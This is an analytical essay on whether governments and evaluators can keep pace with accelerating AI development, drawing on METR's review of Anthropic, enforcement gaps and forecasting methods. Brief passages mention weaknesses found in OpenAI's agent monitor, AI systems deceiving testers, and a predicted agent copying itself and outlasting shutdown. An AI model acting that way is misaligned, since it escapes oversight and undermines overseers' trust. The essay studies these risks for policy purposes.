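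Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is an index combining many benchmark scores. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

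Outsiders cannot fully check that conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could tell readers only when it relied on redacted evidence. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making its models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion.

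Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His concern is legitimate, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could make the danger worse. But it doesn't explain why a public authority shouldn't read the evidence in confidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal for Congress to demand it by subpoena. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build ever more capable successors.)

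METR's access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report revealed a difference that outsiders would have missed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that progress had become significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it was less certain and described exceeding a factor of 2 as plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

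METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for accelerated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the investigation, went further, writing in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

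METR (2026) had also written in May that Anthropic's earlier report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control over the report. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found weaknesses in it. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this.

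AI's overseers are less independent of one another than their number suggests. METR provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, works with the UK AI Security Institute and belongs to a consortium run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. If METR overlooked a danger, these bodies might overlook it too.

### Reasons to act

AI companies have good reasons to prevent a disaster, which could ruin their business and harm their own staff. But they also gain from releasing a model before their competitors, and most of the harm from losing control of it would fall on people outside the company.

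Fines change that calculation less than their size suggests. Suppose a company with €30 billion in annual sales thinks that skipping a safety check carries a 20% chance of the maximum European fine, which is €900 million. The expected penalty is €180 million, or about two days' sales. If the check would delay a new model by a month, skipping it could look profitable. The Commission's power to keep a model off the European market may be a stronger deterrent, because the company could lose sales for much longer.

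Companies have kept earlier promises unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their commitments to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only slightly above half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores were based only on public information, and companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail, so some of those that scored zero may have had good protection that outsiders could not confirm.

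The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, with a C+. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. Like the pandemic rankings of 2019, the grades may reveal missing plans, but they have not been shown to predict how a company will behave in an emergency.

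AI companies' conduct in 2026 gives grounds for both trust and scepticism. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their own breaches, and Anthropic gave METR extensive access even though the results could embarrass it. But Anthropic also withheld a model from Britain and kept most of METR's best evidence from the public.

Public officials also have competing goals. Trump cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked a draft of his executive order, and said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. The European Commission has a clearer duty to enforce the AI Act, and the summer's breaches are its first major test, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Evaluators depend on companies to invite them in, and METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that a team member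 had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

### Acting in time

The Commission sent its requests for information about three months after OpenAI's disclosure in July. If it opens a formal investigation in December or January, five or six months will have passed since the disclosure. Careful lawyers might consider that quick. But if METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic can make as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year, and the models under investigation may be obsolete by the time the Commission reaches a decision.

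A company can act much faster than a regulator because it can slow its own work without waiting for a legal process. Seikouri reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to slow down because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors. But a pause by one company would give governments very little extra time if its competitors carried on.

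### The eight signals

The failure signals drawn from the earlier cases give a mixed picture of how institutions are handling loss of control.

| Failure signal | Evidence that it is present | Evidence against | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No single body in charge | The EU, Washington, two states and Britain each oversee part of the problem | The AI Office directly supervises the most advanced models offered in Europe | Yes |
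| Data controlled by the regulated | Anthropic redacted METR's evidence and withheld a model from Britain | The Commission can demand documents and access | Yes |
| Officials resisting inquiry | The White House has kept its framework for reviewing models secret | The Commission questioned both companies about the breaches | Partly |
| Important risks left out of scope | The AI Act exempts research, and companies use models before release | California requires summaries of risks from internal use | Yes |
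| Rules without enforcement | The accord is nonbinding, and the Commission is still assessing replies about the breaches | Its enforcement powers are only four months old | Partly |
| Findings left undone | Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed its repairs to its monitoring system | OpenAI says it has made the most important repairs | Partly |
| Harm delayed or spread thinly | The worst harm lies in the future and would affect everyone | The summer's breaches had immediate, identifiable victims | Partly |
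| No cheap substitute | Companies that hold back their best models may lose customers to competitors | They can keep using older models while they test new ones | Partly |

Three clear signals would match the count for asbestos in 1931 and ozone in 1974, so the total is not much use. Gaps in scope were the most useful sign in the earlier cases because they often showed where harm would occur. For AI, the most important gap is when a company is testing a model or using it internally, before it goes on sale. Both of the summer's breaches happened during testing, and lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies at that stage.

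That gap is narrower than the one that left ships' laggers unprotected in 1931. The EU requires notice of advanced models under development, and California asks about risks from internal use. Evaluators have also studied the companies from the inside. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to internal tools, though it kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But a company can end a voluntary arrangement when it finds it inconvenient.

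The evidence of resistance to inquiry is harder to interpret. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), groups from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish its framework for reviewing advanced models, arguing that Congress needed to see it before writing its own rules. Keeping the framework secret is different from refusing to investigate, which is what regulators did with derivatives in 1998, and parts of a security review may need to stay secret. But outsiders cannot tell whether the government tests only for dangers such as hacking or also for loss of control, so they have little basis for assuming that it tests for both.

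It is also too early to say whether institutions will act on what they learn. The American accord's deadlines are at least public, unlike the lessons from Britain's pandemic exercises that had not been fully implemented. From 1 January 2027, anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are and what those auditors are allowed to examine.

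## Forecasting whether AI oversight will be adequate

AI oversight will be adequate if institutions manage the risk in time. Forecasting whether they will requires guessing how governments and companies will react to future events. People who worry about AI have argued about this since at least 2013, and some of their predictions are now old enough to check.

### An argument for hope

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, asked whether the world's political and business leaders would handle the arrival of human-level AI "just fine" without special efforts by people like his own staff. He also published an argument for answering yes, whose basic structure came from Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk. Muehlhauser did not believe the argument himself and warned that Shulman might not endorse the details. It has three premises:

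1. Visible signs will come before human-level AI.
2. Leaders who see the signs will take safety measures.
3. Those measures will be good enough.

The prediction of visible signs has held up well. It was based on computers' fairly smooth improvement at tasks such as vision, speech and games. Not everyone at MIRI expected progress to stay smooth. In a 2011 debate Yudkowsky described "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team's program learns to rewrite itself and becomes vastly more intelligent within weeks or hours. Muehlhauser put the chance of no visible signs at more than 10%.

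*My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (Barnett, 2023) judged the basement scenario very unlikely. By then Congress had held a hearing on AI risk, Britain had hosted an international summit, and leading scientists had signed a statement about extinction. In 2026 AI models under test broke into other organisations' systems, making the risk harder to overlook.

But a sign helps only if it reaches people who can act on it. Shulman's argument relied partly on someone being able to track AI's growing ability to improve itself. METR has tried to do that at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In the 1980s, by contrast, British, American and Japanese scientists could each measure the ozone over Antarctica themselves.

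It is less certain that leaders will act on the risks they see. Asteroids were an encouraging example in the argument. NASA did find most of the largest ones, but Congress then underfunded the search for smaller ones. The case histories are just as mixed. Governments agreed to limit CFCs 28 months after British scientists reported the ozone hole, but Congress never adopted GAO's main proposal on derivatives.

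The argument also rested on self-interest, since an AI catastrophe could kill the leaders too. Muehlhauser collected opinions on this in a follow-up post, *Elites and AI*. Anna Salamon of MIRI reasoned that nobody profits if AI kills everyone, so people have a strong incentive to solve the problem together. The economist James Miller compared investing in dangerous AI to backing a racehorse whose defeat would end the world, because the bet either pays off or stops mattering. His comparison fits small investors better than it fits a government or a leading AI company, which, unlike a gambler, can change the odds of disaster.

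Miller's other worry does apply to the people in charge. Two rival countries might both prefer to develop AI slowly, but each would gain by speeding up if the other went slowly, and would fear falling behind if the other went fast. Self-interest can also fail to motivate a leader who doesn't believe in the danger. According to Cummings, Boris Johnson still thought COVID-19 was a scare story in February 2020, two months before he was in intensive care with it.

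The weakest premise is that the safety measures will be good enough. The argument suggested that leaders could find the best experts by simple markers such as Nobel prizes, but two partners at Long-Term Capital Management won the Nobel prize in economics a year before the fund nearly collapsed. The argument also suggested that early AI systems could help make later ones safe. They may, but METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up in Anthropic's progress, so AI's help also leaves less time to make them safe.

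Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Elites and AI*, gave a better reason for hope. He expected each problem in controlling AI to be only slightly harder than the one before, and companies to have commercial reasons to fix systems that misbehave. His argument holds if failures show up quickly. But asbestos manufacturers could go 25 years without seeing the cancers their dust caused, and an AI system that deceived its testers would also seem to be working properly. The cryptographer Wei Dai thought that leaders might try to slow AI down at the last minute, but probably too late.

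*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports on two rounds of questions put to 29 European AI experts in mid-2024. They broadly agreed that whether Europe's rules last will depend more on enforcement than on their original scope. The asbestos case only partly supports this view. Stricter inspectors would have helped factory workers, but not the laggers who insulated ships, because the rules did not cover them.

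Muehlhauser's own answer was "probably not". He thought leaders often failed to act effectively despite plenty of warning, and he expected their safety measures to fall short. Sinick, who reviewed past cases for MIRI, was more hopeful, noting that people had used only two nuclear weapons in war although more than 10,000 existed. Muehlhauser cautioned that the opinions he had gathered were not representative of any group. He also admitted that the argument for hope was not strictly valid. A chain of likely steps can lead to an unlikely conclusion. If each of three premises has a 75% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is only 42%.

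### Do people sleepwalk into disaster?

The philosopher Schubert (2016) argued in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* that forecasters tend to underestimate how hard people will work to avert a disaster they can see coming. He called this tendency sleepwalk bias, and it is the opposite of the mistake that worried Muehlhauser. His examples include Karl Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a bloody revolution, forecasts that the world would run out of resources, and the year 2000 computer problem.

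He suggested two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. People also confuse a prediction, which is what they would bet on, with a warning, which is what they expect if nobody acts.

Readers of the post replied with examples of disasters that people had failed to prevent. Diplomats had more than a month to stop the crisis that became the First World War. Before 2008, traders assumed that the authorities had recessions under control, which is close to deference by default. Schubert answered that he had claimed only that forecasters, on average, overestimate how often people sleepwalk into disaster, not that people always act in time.

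Testing that claim would require a representative sample of predictions, as another reader pointed out. Well-known failed prophecies are no more representative than well-known catastrophes. Some of the predicted disasters may never have been coming, in which case we can't learn how people respond to risks from the fact that they didn't happen. The year 2000 problem is hard to classify for this reason, since Italy got through it with little preparation.

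COVID-19 provided evidence for both sides. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, an online essay from the pandemic's first year, collects predictions by amateurs and government scientists who expected weaker restrictions or less public compliance than there turned out to be. But the British experts in Recchia's survey badly underestimated how far the pandemic would go. Both findings make sense if governments prepare badly and then react strongly. A strong late reaction can end an epidemic wave, but it would help much less against a danger that nobody could reverse once it had begun.

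Schubert later listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. The danger may come too fast, be hard to observe, or seem less urgent to voters than other problems. Conflict or free-riding may prevent cooperation, or the technical problem may prove harder than people expected. He gave artificial general intelligence as a possible example of a danger that is hard to observe. AI now at least partly meets several of the other conditions. Anthropic's models may be improving twice as fast as before, and the United States fears losing its lead to China. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also reports that AI rose more slowly among the public's concerns in 2025 than participants in the group's survey had predicted.

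Barnett was hopeful about AI oversight in particular. He objected to stories in which humanity stays "asleep at the wheel", and gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models before 2035. His main evidence was President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on his first day back in office. Barnett had allowed for bad policy, and worried more about clumsy rules than about a lack of them, but he did not discuss the possibility of a government acting and then reversing what it had done.

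In a survey of experts reported in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, more than 70% thought that a binding treaty or a serious AI accident would make international governance more coherent, and only 9% expected an accident to make little difference. But if the accident were the harm that oversight was supposed to prevent, the improvement would come too late.

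### Warnings that defeat themselves

A forecast can change the event it describes. If scientists predict a deadly flood, and the government believes them and builds a dike that prevents it, the prediction turns out to be wrong. Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a blog post that builds on one by Schubert, explains how this makes disasters difficult to forecast.

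Suppose an influential forecaster announces that the chance of a disaster is *p*, and a higher *p* prompts more precautions. If the true chance then becomes 0.6 − 0.5*p*, announcing 60% would make it 30% and announcing 10% would make it 55%, so both forecasts would be wrong. Announcing 40% would make the true chance 40%, so an accurate forecast exists. A reader of the post pointed out that there is always at least one accurate forecast when the true chance varies continuously with the announced one.

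But governments often respond in large steps. Suppose they do nothing when the announced chance is below 50%, which leaves the true chance at 70%, and otherwise impose strict controls, which cut it to 20%. Then every forecast is wrong. For example, announcing 70% triggers the controls and so lowers the true chance to 20%, while announcing 20% leaves it at 70%.

A conditional forecast avoids this problem by giving a separate probability for each government response, such as 70% if governments do nothing and 20% if they impose controls. It also shows governments how much difference they can make. Two people who seem to disagree about AI may only be assuming different policies, and conditional forecasts would reveal that.

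A respected forecaster's announcement that AI oversight will probably be adequate can also make adequate oversight less likely, because voters and officials may ease the pressure needed to achieve it. In Shepherd and Kay's experiments, people who saw the government as competent took less interest in the crisis it was handling, which makes this effect plausible. Schubert warned against treating sleepwalk bias as a reason to do less about catastrophic risks.

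Nobody can fully score a pair of conditional forecasts, because only one of the conditions comes true. Such forecasts can also mislead about cause and effect. Governments are most likely to impose strict controls when AI looks most dangerous, so catastrophe could be more common in worlds with controls even if the controls reduce the risk.

Good examples of forecasts about AI oversight are still scarce. In a 2023 workshop that Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran with the Future of Life Institute, participants estimated the chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. The median estimate was 51% or 68%, depending on hardware policy. But only five or six people answered a typical question, so replacing one participant could have changed the median noticeably.

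The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a larger effort, a survey from May and June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

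Participants explained that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. But the institute varied the speed of AI progress, not the quality of oversight, so the difference between the rows doesn't show how much a good regulator would help.

### Long inaction, then sudden change

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied how American policy developed on subjects such as nuclear power, pesticides and smoking. They found long periods of little change broken by short bursts of large change. They called the pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology.

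Their explanation starts with limited attention. A president or a legislature can deal with only a few subjects at a time and leaves the rest to specialists, who often share a favourable view of the activity they oversee and make only small changes in response to small complaints. Then an accident or a new argument changes how people see the subject, other politicians and agencies take it up, and their involvement attracts more. For example, Americans saw nuclear power as a promising new energy source in the 1950s, but in the 1970s it came to look like a hazard, and Congress broke up the commission that had both promoted and regulated it.

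Jones and Baumgartner later found a similar pattern in government budgets. Most spending categories changed very little from year to year. Very large changes were rare, but a bell curve would predict even fewer of them, and more moderate changes than there were.

Several quiet years are therefore weak evidence that nothing will ever happen, and predicting that a major change will come is much easier than predicting when. If a major change has a 10% chance each year, there is a 90% chance that next year will be quiet but a 65% chance of a major change within ten years.

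American AI policy partly fits the pattern. In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. On 2 June 2026, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government testing of advanced models before release. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* argues that models as capable as Mythos would force any government to respond.

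The executive order on AI testing did not look inevitable at the time. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the order, reports that observers had believed for several days that opponents had killed it. A forecaster could have correctly predicted that a powerful model would eventually lead the White House to change its position and still have gotten the month wrong. Calling the order inevitable, as Transformer does, also invites hindsight bias, though safety advocates had predicted this kind of reversal for years.

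The order shifted the administration's direction sharply but changed the rules only modestly. The American law firm Arnold & Porter, in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), calls it the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI. But Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the White House cut the government's maximum review period from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30. Transformer notes that the order covers only cyber risks and does not specify what happens if a model proves too dangerous.

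A burst of change can also go the wrong way or stop too early. In 2000, Congress acted decisively on derivatives by exempting many of them from oversight. Britain regulated asbestos quickly in 1931, then left those rules in place for 38 years. Officials tend to use whatever plan is ready when a burst comes, so the quality of the proposals written between bursts matters a great deal. If the AI rules adopted in the next burst leave out internal use, that gap may last a long time.

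### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five claims behind deference by default is 80% likely to be true of loss of control over AI. These claims range from an institution knowing about the risk to it acting in time.

If the five conditions are independent and each has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If an institution always meets either all five or none, the chance is 80%. Two forecasters who agree on the probability of each condition could therefore differ by 47 points on the probability that all five hold. The true figure is probably between 33% and 80%, and weighting the two equally gives (33% + 80%) ÷ 2, or about 56%.

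A forecaster could start instead from a reference class of past cases. Four of the five case histories involved a serious real risk, and institutions managed only one of them, ozone, in time, which suggests a 25% chance that AI oversight will be adequate. In the further tests of the failure signals, institutions succeeded in three of six cases, or 50%. The United States avoided most of the harm from thalidomide, programmers dealt with the year 2000 problem, and NASA found the large asteroids, but Britain and West Germany failed on thalidomide, and Britain acted too late on mad cow disease. Someone who thinks AI will come to resemble tap water, with routine tests and quick feedback, might start at 90%.

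Suppose the forecaster then learns that an auditor found a serious fault a year ago and the company has not fixed it. If such a failure signal turns up in 60% of cases that end in failure and 30% of those that end well, it halves the odds of success. A forecast of 50% would therefore fall to 33%, as the odds go from 1:1 to 1:2.

| Starting point | Before the signal | After the signal |
|---|---|---|
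| Five conditions, independent | 33% | 20% |
| Five conditions, equal weight to both possibilities | 56% | 39% |
| Five conditions, rising and falling together | 80% | 67% |
| Serious real risks in the five case histories | 25% | 14% |
| The six further tests | 50% | 33% |
| Routine regulation (assumed) | 90% | 82% |

The signal lowers the estimate by at most 17 points, while the choice of reference class changes it by up to 65. A forecaster who gives a single figure without naming the reference class therefore omits the choice that affects it most. Neither set of past cases is a fair sample, because both include cases that people remember for how they ended.

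Looking for a signal is useful even if the forecaster finds none. On the same assumptions, someone who started at 50%, looked for unrepaired faults and found none should move up to 64%. Each fact should count only once, though. If Anthropic's redactions have already lowered the estimated chance that regulators have enough information, they should not also lower the final figure as a separate signal.

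Gaps in the rules would barely change the estimate, since they were present at all eight decision dates.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have done well on some simple questions about AI law. Metaculus users' final forecast in *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) was a 99% chance that the Act would cover the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and it did. The final forecast in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* was a 1% chance of a binding federal law on AI before 2026, and Congress passed no such law. These successes are less impressive than they look because forecasters could keep updating until the answer was nearly certain.

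Predictions made a year ahead are a harder test. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has made and graded 69 predictions since 2018. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Of the seven policy predictions, three were hits, three were partial hits and one was a miss.

The review wrongly predicted in 2022 that an elected politician would back regulating AI laboratories like biosafety laboratories. In 2023 it correctly predicted that global governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments. It was partly right in 2024 that Europe would implement the AI Act more softly than expected. In 2025 it predicted that Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. State of AI Report's *Federal vs state AI regulation* explains that the order told the Justice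 Department to challenge state laws in court instead of trying to nullify them directly, and no Supreme Court ruling has followed.

Seven predictions are too few for a reliable success rate, and the review is a self-assessment. It gave partial credit for predicting an investigation into a media company's misuse of AI in the 2024 American election, with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time."

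Events in 2026 showed that it is also hard to decide what counts as action. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* asked whether this would happen that year. The statute or order must impose at least one new safety requirement on a private company, according to the criteria quoted in Manifold's question of the same name. Trump's voluntary order in June did not settle the question, and in July the forecast stood at 21%.

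Ten days after that order, the government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension was forceful, but it narrowly missed the criterion in a Forecasting Research Institute question about governments restricting an AI system's release, because Anthropic had already released the models. A forecaster could have predicted both the order and the suspension without earning credit for either.

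In September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Congress had almost no chance left to act before the November elections.

### What forecasters expect now

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Experts who expected early action thought AI had already become dangerous enough to prompt it, while those who expected a long wait thought companies' voluntary restraint would substitute for government action.

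Other, older forecasts are less hopeful. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) quoted a 35% chance of mandatory federal safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029. Forecasters in sandman's *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (2025) gave a 60% chance that at least one of the most advanced models released in 2029 would lack an outside check for dangerous capabilities. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* showed a 16% chance of a treaty on AI development that includes both the United States and China by 2030, and 25% by 2035, though only 22 people had taken part. All these figures predate the policy changes of June 2026, so the estimates for safety checks and a treaty may now be too low, and the estimate for unchecked models too high.

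None of these questions is about whether oversight will be adequate. A government could meet the institute's criterion by restricting one release while a more dangerous model ran unsupervised inside another company. The closest is another question in Metaculus' collection, on whether the policy response will be insufficient if AI kills more than a million people before 2050. The 34 forecasters put the chance of an insufficient response at 78%, but that figure applies only if prevention has already failed.

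### Dates to watch in 2027

Several events in 2027 could provide better evidence. Forecasters should decide beforehand how each result would change their estimate, because any result will tend to look expected afterwards.

| Date | Event | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | The six companies in the White House accord should have hired auditors, and New York's AI law takes effect | Auditors can examine models in internal use and publish what they find | Companies miss the deadline or keep the auditors' remit secret |
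| January, if not earlier | The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic | The Commission establishes that its powers cover testing | The research exemption blocks it and nobody proposes a change |
| 3 January | The new Congress meets | Congress passes binding duties that cover internal use | Congress overrides state laws without replacing them |
| 31 January | The companies' minimum standards for safety controls are due | Outsiders can read the standards and check compliance | The standards are late, vague or secret |
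| December | Europe's postponed rules for high-risk uses of AI take effect | The rules start on schedule | Governments postpone them again |

The new Congress may matter most, though it is unlikely to act in its first weeks. Democrats made gains in November, and Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the results could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not end the patchwork of American rules. The European Union's December deadline mostly concerns familiar harms, so whether the EU meets it is better evidence of its ability to keep to a timetable than of its ability to prevent a loss of control of AI.

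An unscheduled event could be more informative than any of these. One of the State of AI Report's open predictions for 2027 is that an AI agent will copy itself outside its environment and keep running after its operators shut down the original. Another is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a leading company's model. Either would be the kind of visible sign that Shulman's argument relied on, and the response over the following months would test whether leaders act on such signs.
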